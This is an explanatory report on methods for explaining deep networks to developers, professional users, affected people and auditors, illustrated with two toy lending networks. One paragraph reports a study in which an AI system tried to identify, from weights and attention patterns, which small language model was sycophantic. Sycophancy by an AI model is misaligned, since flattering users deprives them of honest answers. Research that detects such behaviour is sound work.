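# Explaining deep learning models to different audiences with attribution, internal visualisation and counterfactuals

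## What a deep network computes and three ways to explain it

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers write the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but not the rules the finished network uses to tell a tumour from healthy tissue or a good borrower from a bad one. Those rules come from training and exist only as numbers inside the network. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how to explain to people what those numbers do. Much of it is post hoc, meaning that the explanation comes after training and leaves the network unchanged.

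Four broad groups of people want such an account. Developers build and repair the network. Professional users, such as a doctor with a scan or a loan officer with an application, act on its output. The people affected, such as the patient or the applicant, may never use the software themselves. Auditors and regulators check the network against a standard or a law. An explanation that serves one group can be useless to another, partly because the available methods answer different questions.

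### Units, weights and gradients

The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the columns of an application form. A unit, or neuron, takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. It then puts the sum through an activation function, and what comes out is the unit's activation. The most popular activation function, according to the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which is the larger of the sum and zero:

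ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1. For the inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 1.5 − 1 + 1 = 1.5, so the activation is 1.5. For the inputs 1 and 3, the sum is 0.5 − 3 + 1 = −1.5, so the activation is 0. A layer is a set of such units that receive the same inputs. A deep network stacks several layers, and the last one produces the output.

Without ReLU's bend at zero, the extra layers would add nothing. If X is the input and W1, b1, W2 and b2 are the weights and biases of two layers, then, as *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows, (XW1 + b1)W2 + b2 = X(W1W2) + (b1W2 + b2), which is a single layer with weights W1W2 and biases b1W2 + b2. Such a network would hardly need explaining, since each input's share of the result would be its value times its weight. Putting ReLU between the layers prevents this collapse and lets the network represent rules in which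 the effect of one input depends on the others. Because of that dependence, we can no longer read each input's share from the weights.

Many methods of explanation also use the gradient, which lists, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one (at exactly zero it does not exist, and software uses 0 by convention). The unit above therefore has the gradient (0.5, −1) at its first pair of inputs and (0, 0) at its second. A gradient of zero means that small changes to the inputs have no effect at that point, but the inputs can still matter. Raising the first input from 1 to 5, for example, would switch the unit back on. Training also uses gradients, taken with respect to the weights. The training program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples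 and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

### Why a person learns little from the weights

Anyone who has a network's parameters, which are its weights and biases, can inspect the whole computation, but there are too many parameters for a person to read. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion, which would take about 89,000 years to read at one per second without a break.

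However, most weights are hard to interpret even one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on four small language models. They set a single weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write short rules describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where a rule applied. The weight passed if this recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, if restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter, and if the result also held on new text. In the two ordinary models, 1.5% and 0.4% of the sampled weights passed. In two models whose training had forced about 98 to 99% of the weights to zero, 9.6% and 15% of the remaining weights passed.

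Examining units instead of weights is of limited help, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that the features have to share units. Sparse training also eases this problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits for simple tasks (the parts of the network that carry them out) were about 16 times smaller in sparse networks than in ordinary ones of similar quality. This is useful to someone about to train a network, but does little for someone who has to explain an ordinary one already in use.

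AI systems can now read weights to some extent. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises experiments in which Takehi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the printed weights of small networks. Astra correctly named the shape drawn by each of three image generators with 23,824 weights. It also named the language that each of three text models with 7.2 million parameters was trained on, using the models' middle layers. It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models with 270 million parameters was sycophantic (prone to flattering its user). It succeeded on all three pairs once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show what parts of a text a model draws on while it runs.

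Other results are less encouraging. Liu and Yang (2026), as reported in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), found that the same system read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Together with the 7.2-million-parameter result, this suggests that what the system is asked matters as much as the network's size, and recognising a training language may well be easier than working out a computation. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's arithmetic on the outer layers was accurate, but there was no sign that it traced the steps in between. It mistook a satellite-photograph classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal pictures. When Ahmed shuffled the order of another network's outputs, Claude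 still grouped them correctly but misread every pair of classes it tried to interpret, apparently because it relied on the usual order of a well-known dataset. Most of these were single runs, but they give a reason to be careful with fluent descriptions of weights that nobody has checked by running the network.

### Three questions about a network

The usual methods of explanation do run the network, and they differ in what they look for.

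Feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a score for its contribution to one particular output. For an image, the scores are often shown as a heat map over the picture. They are always relative to a baseline, such as a black image or an average applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against treating the scores as causal effects, which would require assumptions about how the data arose that authors rarely state and that rarely hold. The scores also do not describe how the network gets from input to output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a map of influential pixels does not show how the network represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer.

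A developer may instead want to know what the network has learned to detect in general. Internal visualisation shows what a unit, a combination of units or a circuit responds to, using real examples, synthetic images or graphs. Barez and colleagues trace the modern form of this work to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the deeper layers detected increasingly complex patterns. Other researchers found units in text models that track quotation marks, brackets or line length. Finding such a unit shows what the network can detect, but does not establish that the unit contributed to a given output.

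The word "feature" causes some confusion because these two literatures use it differently. In feature attribution, it means a part of the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inside of networks use it for any meaningful piece of information they can extract from the activations.

A counterfactual explanation presents a changed version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, for which the network gives another output. It might show the same loan application with a lower debt, or the same scan without a shadow. Finding one means fixing the output and searching for a change that produces it, whereas answering a counterfactual query in causal research means fixing the change and working out what the output would have been. Several changes often produce the same output, and finding one of them does not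 reveal how much each part of the original input contributed. The explanation also describes only the network, so it does not show whether an applicant can lower the debt or would repay the loan afterwards.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one output for one input, while a global explanation covers the network's behaviour over all the inputs it may receive. Attributions and counterfactuals are local in their basic form. The visualisation of a unit is global in that it draws on many inputs, but it covers only a small part of the network.

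People easily mistake a local explanation for a global one. An applicant who learns that debt counted heavily in a refusal may conclude that the lender always weighs debt heavily, which a single case cannot establish. Averaging local scores over thousands of applicants gives something closer to a global picture, but it can hide a factor's influence. If a factor raises the score of half the applicants and lowers that of the other half by the same amount, its average local score is zero, even though it affected every applicant. Findings about the inside of a network carry a similar risk. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked at weights across all kinds of text because earlier work had shown that a component can do different things on different inputs.

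### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take both definitions from earlier work and argue that it is dangerous to conflate the two, as researchers sometimes do. One of their examples is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Its output may read very well, but nothing ties it to the model's computation. In another example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge believes it shows how the model reached its prediction.

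So asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. Measuring how well they work with it doesn't show whether it accurately describes the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because a highlighted comma looks odd and would make them cautious, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

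Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly, and each test relies on assumptions. A common assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It would follow that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. However, Barez and colleagues cite work in which models with the same outputs compute them by very different means, one from robust features and another from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In such cases, a good method may need to give different explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness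 as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so there will nearly always be an input on which it fails. In practice, it needs to be faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

### Two lenders with different rules

A large network has no known rule against which to check an explanation. The examples here are therefore two imaginary lenders, each using a network so small that a person can read its rule directly from the formula.

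Both networks take two inputs. The first, x1, is 1 if the applicant has recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The second, x2, is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise. The output, y, is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval.

Lender A refuses only if both risk factors are present. Its network has one unit, with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Lender B refuses if at least one factor is present. Its unit has weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, and the network subtracts the unit's activation from 1:

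y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The same applicant, who has missed a payment and has high debt, applies to both. For the input (1,1), lender A computes ReLU(1) = 1 and lender B computes 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 − 0 = 1, so both refuse. Four inputs are possible, and their outputs make up the complete behaviour of each lender:

| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | Lender A (y) | Lender B (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
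| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

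## Deciding who is asking and what they need to know

A developer, a loan officer, an applicant and a regulator would each use an explanation of the same loan refusal for a different purpose, so "explain the model" is too vague a request to work from. It makes sense to choose a method only once the request has become a question that a particular person asks for a particular purpose.

### From a purpose to a question

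A developer looking for a fault usually starts from an output that is clearly wrong and asks why the network produced it. Since the same fault may affect other inputs, the developer then asks how the network decides in general. A loan officer deciding whether to rely on one output also asks why the network produced it, and needs to know how often the network is wrong about similar applicants. An applicant who wants a different decision asks why the lender did not approve the loan and what would have to change. To contest the decision, the applicant needs evidence that the lender made a mistake or acted unfairly. A regulator certifying the system cares less about any one applicant and asks how the network decides in general and how its outputs change when the inputs vary.

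The wording of the question matters even for networks as small as the two lenders'. If the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", both lenders can truthfully mention the missed payment and the high debt. If the applicant asks "What if I paid off the debt?", lender A can say it would approve the loan, but lender B would still refuse with only the missed payment left. An applicant who had asked only why could pay off the debt, reapply to lender B and be refused again.

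Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of such questions by working out which ones existing methods could answer. Six of its nine categories concern the model's behaviour: how it works overall, why it gave an output, why it did not give another, what would happen if the input changed, what change would produce a different output ("how to be that"), and what changes would leave the output as it is ("how to still be this"). The other three concern the training data, the output and the model's performance. They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank covered 124 of them. Another 22 were too specific to one product to generalise, and the remaining 24 included questions about what a term meant and how the system would change over time.

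The designers often ranked "why" at or near the top. It tended to come up after a surprising output, so people who ask why often want to know why they did not get what they expected. One designer had tried LIME, a feature attribution method, on a tool for managing clothing stock. LIME could identify an item's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, but it did not show whether a skinny cut would have done better. The value of an answer also depends on what the person can do next. A supply chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late can do little about bad weather but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call.

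Questions about performance ranked low, especially for users without a background in AI, partly because people found an accuracy figure hard to act on. They wanted to know whether the model was good enough for their task. Only three questions from users were related to "what if" explanations, but few commercial products offered these at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from designers at a single company reporting what their users asked.

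### Why a job title is not enough

Researchers often sort readers by role. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) makes a simple split between explanation for end users and explanation for developers. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same four groups as the start of this report, under the names developers, operators (professional users), validators (auditors) and subjects (the people affected). It also rates each group's knowledge of the domain and of the technology. Such a list helps check that nobody has been forgotten, but it is a poor guide to what any one person needs.

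People with the same role can need different explanations. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that the label "consumer" fits both a doctor and a patient. Both use the model's output to make decisions, but the doctor knows far more medicine.

The same person can also need different explanations at different times. A doctor looking at one scan may want to know which part of it led to the software's diagnosis. If the hospital then asks that doctor to help decide whether to keep the software, the doctor is acting as an auditor and needs to know which kinds of scan the software gets wrong, which a heat map over one scan cannot show. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that roles overlap, and suggest treating each as a mindset that a person can take on.

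Grouping people by role can obscure needs they share. Guides usually list debugging as a developer's need, but patients and nurses may be the first to notice an error. Applicants, lawyers and activists may all want to contest a refusal.

Suresh and colleagues separate what people know from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. A loan applicant may know nothing about neural networks but a lot about how lenders have treated their neighbourhood. Needs fall into three levels, with two long-term goals (understanding and trust) at the top, then seven objectives, such as improving a model, justifying an action or contesting a decision, and then five more immediate tasks. One task can serve several objectives. For example,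 detecting discrimination helps an applicant contest a refusal and helps a loan officer decide whether to follow the network's output. Suresh and colleagues consider methods such as counterfactual explanations last, as ways of carrying out a task.

This scheme handles the doctor easily, since the doctor's objective changes while their knowledge stays the same. Suresh and colleagues tested it by classifying 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the readers and needs in them. This is evidence that the vocabulary is rich enough, but it doesn't show that explanations designed with the scheme work better. The scheme is also demanding for a product team, because three kinds of knowledge in three contexts, combined with seven objectives, already make 63 combinations.

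Sorting by question is more practical. In the interviews by Liao and colleagues, the type of user was only one of five factors that affected what people wanted to know. The others were their motivation, the point at which they were using the system, the type of algorithm or data, and the nature of the decision. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the question bank into a design procedure in which users' questions guide the choice of method, the design and the evaluation. However, a question does not reveal how much the asker already knows, and the answer to "Why this diagnosis?" needs different wording for a patient than for a clinician.

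Dhar and colleagues try to combine these considerations by asking who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. The "what" includes whether the explanation concerns one output or the whole model, whether it describes behaviour or internal workings, and what access and computing it requires. The "how" is a choice between numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

They illustrate the scheme with an imagined hospital, where a model warns a clinician that a heart patient is likely to be readmitted within 30 days. They choose SHAP, a feature attribution method, and show its scores as a ranked bar chart. Yet their table lists SHAP's family of methods as best suited to developers and validators, and the clinician is an operator. They call the table a starting point, and they seem to have chosen the method to answer the question "why this patient?", while the clinician's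 role and training mainly affected the presentation. The choice is weaker on another of their requirements, that the explanation should support "actionable interventions", because a list of the factors behind a high risk does not establish which treatment would lower it. Nobody has tried the design with real clinicians.

All of these schemes start from an individual reader, but organisations often explain things in teams. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explanation as a joint activity that draws on several kinds of expertise, with a human intermediary passing the result to the people affected. At a lender, that intermediary may be the loan officer, who then needs answers to their own question and the applicant's.

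### Who uses explanations in practice

In the early years of commercial use, explanations were mostly used by the people who built the models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The most common readers were machine learning engineers, who wanted to debug a model or check it before release. Feature attribution was the most common method, and no interviewee reported deploying a global method. The study lists eight deployments. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in one each. In none were the readers the people affected by the decisions.

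The interviewees gave several reasons. Explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern, so some organisations wanted an expert to check them first. Other methods were too slow. One insurer hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the computation took too long and mostly turned up outliers. Interviewees also worried that explanations could reveal private data.

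The study defines an end user as someone who receives a model's output or makes a decision based on it. That definition would include loan officers, but the study counts them as domain experts. Its conclusion that explanations rarely reached end users is therefore most reliable for people such as loan applicants. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network, so they may not have been typical.

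A newer survey found a broader intended audience. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who had used post hoc methods about a recent project. Respondents could choose more than one intended audience, and 21 chose machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 chose experts in other fields and 10 chose non-experts. This does not establish that practice has changed since 2019, because 24 of the respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. The survey also covered intended audiences, who may never have read the explanations.

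Twenty respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to enhance trust and 18 to debug or improve a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Enhancing trust is a questionable purpose if the reader has to decide whether to rely on an output, because a useful explanation must sometimes lower that reader's trust in the model.

Many people also seem to start from a familiar tool rather than from a question. In the same survey, 18 respondents chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 because it was popular, but only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), 85% of participants used LIME or a related tool, Anchor, for local explanations of a medical imaging model, possibly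 because they already knew these tools. The results often seemed meaningless to their intended audience.

Organisations have become more systematic about explaining their models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. In studies from before 2022, teams often improvised their explanations without guidance or support. Since 2023, more studies have described defined goals for explainability, internal audits, and staff in healthcare and finance whose job includes designing explanations with domain experts. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so it is better evidence of procedures than of whether readers are better informed. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), an interview study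 of people in industry and academia who work on explaining language software, found low satisfaction with the available methods.

### Matching the question to a method

A simple way to begin is to write a sentence saying who needs to know what, and what they will do with the answer. For example, a refused applicant needs to know the smallest change that would lead to approval, so they can apply again. If nobody can finish the sentence, it is too early to choose a method.

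The choice then depends on access. Some methods only query the model, submitting inputs and observing the outputs. They work on proprietary models, but Dhar and colleagues warn that they can be less faithful to complex models, and that LIME and one version of SHAP often take hundreds of queries. Other methods need gradients, and internal visualisation needs weights and activations. A lender can run a method on an applicant's behalf, so the reader does not need this access personally. Access matters more for an outside auditor, who may not want to depend on the lender's account. The highest of Biecek and Samek's five levels of model evaluation is for tests in which someone with full access to the model actively searches for inputs that make it fail.

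When the access needed to answer a question is missing, it is better to leave that question open than to answer a different one. For example, an auditor who can only send queries to a model cannot find out what a unit inside it detects, and a heat map of the input does not show this either.

The table below extends Liao and colleagues' mapping to cover internal visualisation. The last row lists an ordinary performance test, because a loan officer cannot learn how often the network is wrong from an explanation of a single output.

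| Question | Suitable method | Access required | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did this input produce this output? | Feature attribution | Queries or gradients, depending on the method | What change would alter the output, and whether the same factors matter for other inputs |
| Why this output and not the one I expected? | Counterfactual explanation that leads to the expected output | Queries (gradients can speed up the search) | How much each part of the original input contributed |
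| What if the input changed in this particular way? | Running the network on the changed input | Queries | The effect of any other change, and what would happen outside the network |
| What is the least that would have to change? | Counterfactual explanation with limits on what may change | Queries (gradients can speed up the search) | Whether the person can make the change, and whether the network will still be in use by then |
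| How does the network decide in general? | Attributions for many inputs, or a simpler model that imitates the network | Many queries, or gradients for some attributions | Exceptions that the summary misses, and how the network computes its outputs |
| What does this part of the network detect? | Internal visualisation | Weights and activations | Whether that part contributed to a particular output |
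| How often is the network wrong in cases like this one? | Performance test on similar cases | Queries, plus the correct answers | Why the errors occur, and whether this output is one of them |

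## Computing feature attributions and checking them

Feature attribution is the usual way to explain why an input produced an output, but its several formulas can give different scores for the same output. Some measure how the output changes when each input changes slightly. Others remove an input, or divide the whole difference between the output and the output for a baseline input among the inputs. In the calculations below, the two lenders assess the applicant (1,1), who has a missed payment and high debt. The baseline is (0,0), an applicant with neither, whom both lenders approve.

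### The plain gradient

The simplest score for an input is the gradient of the network's output F at the applicant's own values:

score_i = ∂F/∂x_i

One backward pass through the network produces the scores for all inputs, so the method takes little computation. Lender A's unit has the sum 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. This is positive, so ReLU passes small changes on in full and the gradient is (1,1). Lender B's unit has the sum 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This is negative, so small changes leave ReLU's output at 0 and the gradient is (0,0).

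Lender B approves applicants who have neither factor, yet the scores for B imply that neither contributed to the refusal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this fault with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero. They argue that a method should satisfy an axiom they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

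Two common variants are gradient × input, which multiplies each score by the value of the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. For lender A, gradient × input gives 1 and 1, which add up to twice the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

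IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. For the two lenders, the points on this line are (α, α). Lender A computes ReLU(2α − 1), which is flat until α reaches 0.5 and has the gradient (1,1) after that. Lender B computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α), which has the gradient (1,1) until α reaches 0.5 and is flat after that. Each input therefore gets:

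Lender A: (1 − 0) × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Lender B: (1 − 0) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5

The scores add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general. It is useful for checking the software, which approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. Using too few steps can make the total badly wrong. If we use four steps for Lender B, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, only the first has a nonzero gradient (at 0.5 the unit's sum is exactly zero, which counts as off), so each input gets 0.25 and the total is 0.5 instead of 1. With 100 steps, each input gets 0.49.

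The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is an applicant who also has high debt but has not missed a payment, (0,1). Integrated gradients now gives lender A's missed payment a score of 1 and its debt 0, while both of lender B's scores are 0 because B refuses the baseline applicant too. In images, the usual baseline is black. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is then zero for every black pixel, so a black spot on a scan gets a score of zero even if the network relies on it being dark. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, but more than one input may qualify, since an image of random noise shows no object either.

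They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and they prove that other sets of axioms do single out the method. Such proofs are a reason to use integrated gradients only if one wants a method that satisfies those axioms.

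### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. We start from the baseline, add the applicant's features one at a time, and note how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

Lender A's output stays at 0 when the first feature is added and rises to 1 when the second is added, in either order. Each feature therefore contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, averaging 0.5. Lender B's output rises to 1 with the first feature and stays there, so each feature contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, also averaging 0.5.

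With n features, the general formula is a sum over every set S of the other features:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. With two features, both shares are ½, so the formula gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 for lender A and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 for lender B.

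Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same function and input. For the function min(x1, x2), with the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1 because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

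An exact calculation needs the output for every set of features, and 20 features already form 1,048,576 sets. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore estimates the values. One way is to sample random orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, runs the network on a sample of feature sets and fits a linear model to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. Each set has this weight in the fit, where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size:

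weight(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

With four features, each set of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and each set of two has 0.125, so nearly empty and nearly full sets get the most weight. The coefficients of the full fit are exactly the Shapley values. LIME also fits a linear model, but Lundberg and Lee note that its weights are chosen by rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values.

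Computing SHAP values also requires a definition of an absent feature, since most networks cannot accept missing inputs. The missing value can come from a single baseline, as above, or it can be drawn from other applicants and the outputs averaged. If all four possible applicants are equally common, the second method changes the scores to 0.375 for each feature for lender A and 0.125 for each feature for lender B. B's scores are lower because it refuses three of the four applicants, so its refusal of this applicant differs less from its average output.

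Conditional removal draws the missing value only from applicants who share the features that are present, whereas marginal removal draws it from all applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that half of all applicants have both risk factors and half have neither, and that another lender's network uses only missed payments. Its average output is 0.5. For the applicant (1,1), marginal removal gives the missed payment 0.5 and the debt 0. Conditional removal gives each 0.25, because high debt now implies a missed payment. Conditional removal therefore credits a feature that the network ignores, while marginal removal has to run the network on applicants with only one factor, who do not exist. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional removal but also offer approximations that assume independent features, so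 a reader cannot tell from the name alone which method produced the scores.

### Two rules with the same scores

The table gives the scores of the missed payment and the high debt, in that order. The second row comes from setting one feature to 0 and leaving the other at 1. Lender A then computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so its output changes by 1. Lender B computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1, so its output stays the same.

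| Method | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Change in y after removing that feature alone | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With this baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values cannot distinguish a lender that needs both factors from one that needs either. No formula with the same two properties could, because completeness requires the scores to add up to 1 and symmetry requires the two interchangeable inputs to score equally, so each must get half. The scores in the top two rows distinguish the lenders, but they make lender B's refusal look as if it had no cause, because either factor is enough for a refusal without the other.

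### Heat maps with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. Grad-CAM usually uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, which responds to complex patterns such as parts of objects but still records their positions.

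For the class of interest, with score y, the method first averages the gradient over all Z cells of each feature map A_k. This gives the map a weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

L(i,j) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j))

Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1, and their activations in some cell are 1 and 3. The weighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1, and the heat map shows 0. A doctor looking at the map therefore cannot tell a region that counted against the diagnosis from one that did not matter.

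The map is also coarse. In VGG, an image network, it has only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the map can locate a cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat". For finer detail, they multiply the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, is sharper but does badly in one of the checks below.

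### Words and passages in language models

A language model's output is a text, so attribution first needs a number to explain. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability that the model would produce the same response again. Their method attributes it to the sentences of a document that the model received with the question:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences and record the probability p of the original response.
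2. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and is easier to fit with a linear model.
3. Repeat with other selections, then fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's coefficient as its score.

The fitting procedure pushes most coefficients to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a document of 98 sentences. But a linear model adds up separate effects, so it cannot fully represent a rule like lender B's, where either of two sentences would be enough. Each fitted model also applies to only one example, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes, so a new response needs a new fit.

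The scores show which sentences led the model to its response. These may not be the sentences that support the response. If the model misinterprets a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, a high score for that sentence is correct even though the sentence does not support the statement.

The way words are grouped can change an explanation considerably. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people choose the groups themselves. In its example, GPT-4o mini advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, because the customer does not eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the relevant sentences but did not show whether the model had noticed that the tartare was the only dish. When the user split the sentences into phrases, the relevant phrases scored highly and a deletion-based measure of fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.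 This is only one example, and finer groups require more computation because they create more features to test.

Attribution is more complicated when a model writes out its reasoning, because a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer through the intermediate steps. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence through those steps. The test deleted prompt sentences in order of their attribution scores and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. On two of the paper's datasets, the method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

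### Randomising the network

A heat map that outlines the right object may not explain the network's decision, because a simple edge detector would outline the object too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. If a method explains what the network has learned, its map should change greatly when the weights are randomised.

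When the network's weights were randomised, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so its outline stays visible in the map whatever the network computes. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, and the maps from these two methods still showed the structure of the input. The check should therefore compare the signed scores as well as the pictures.

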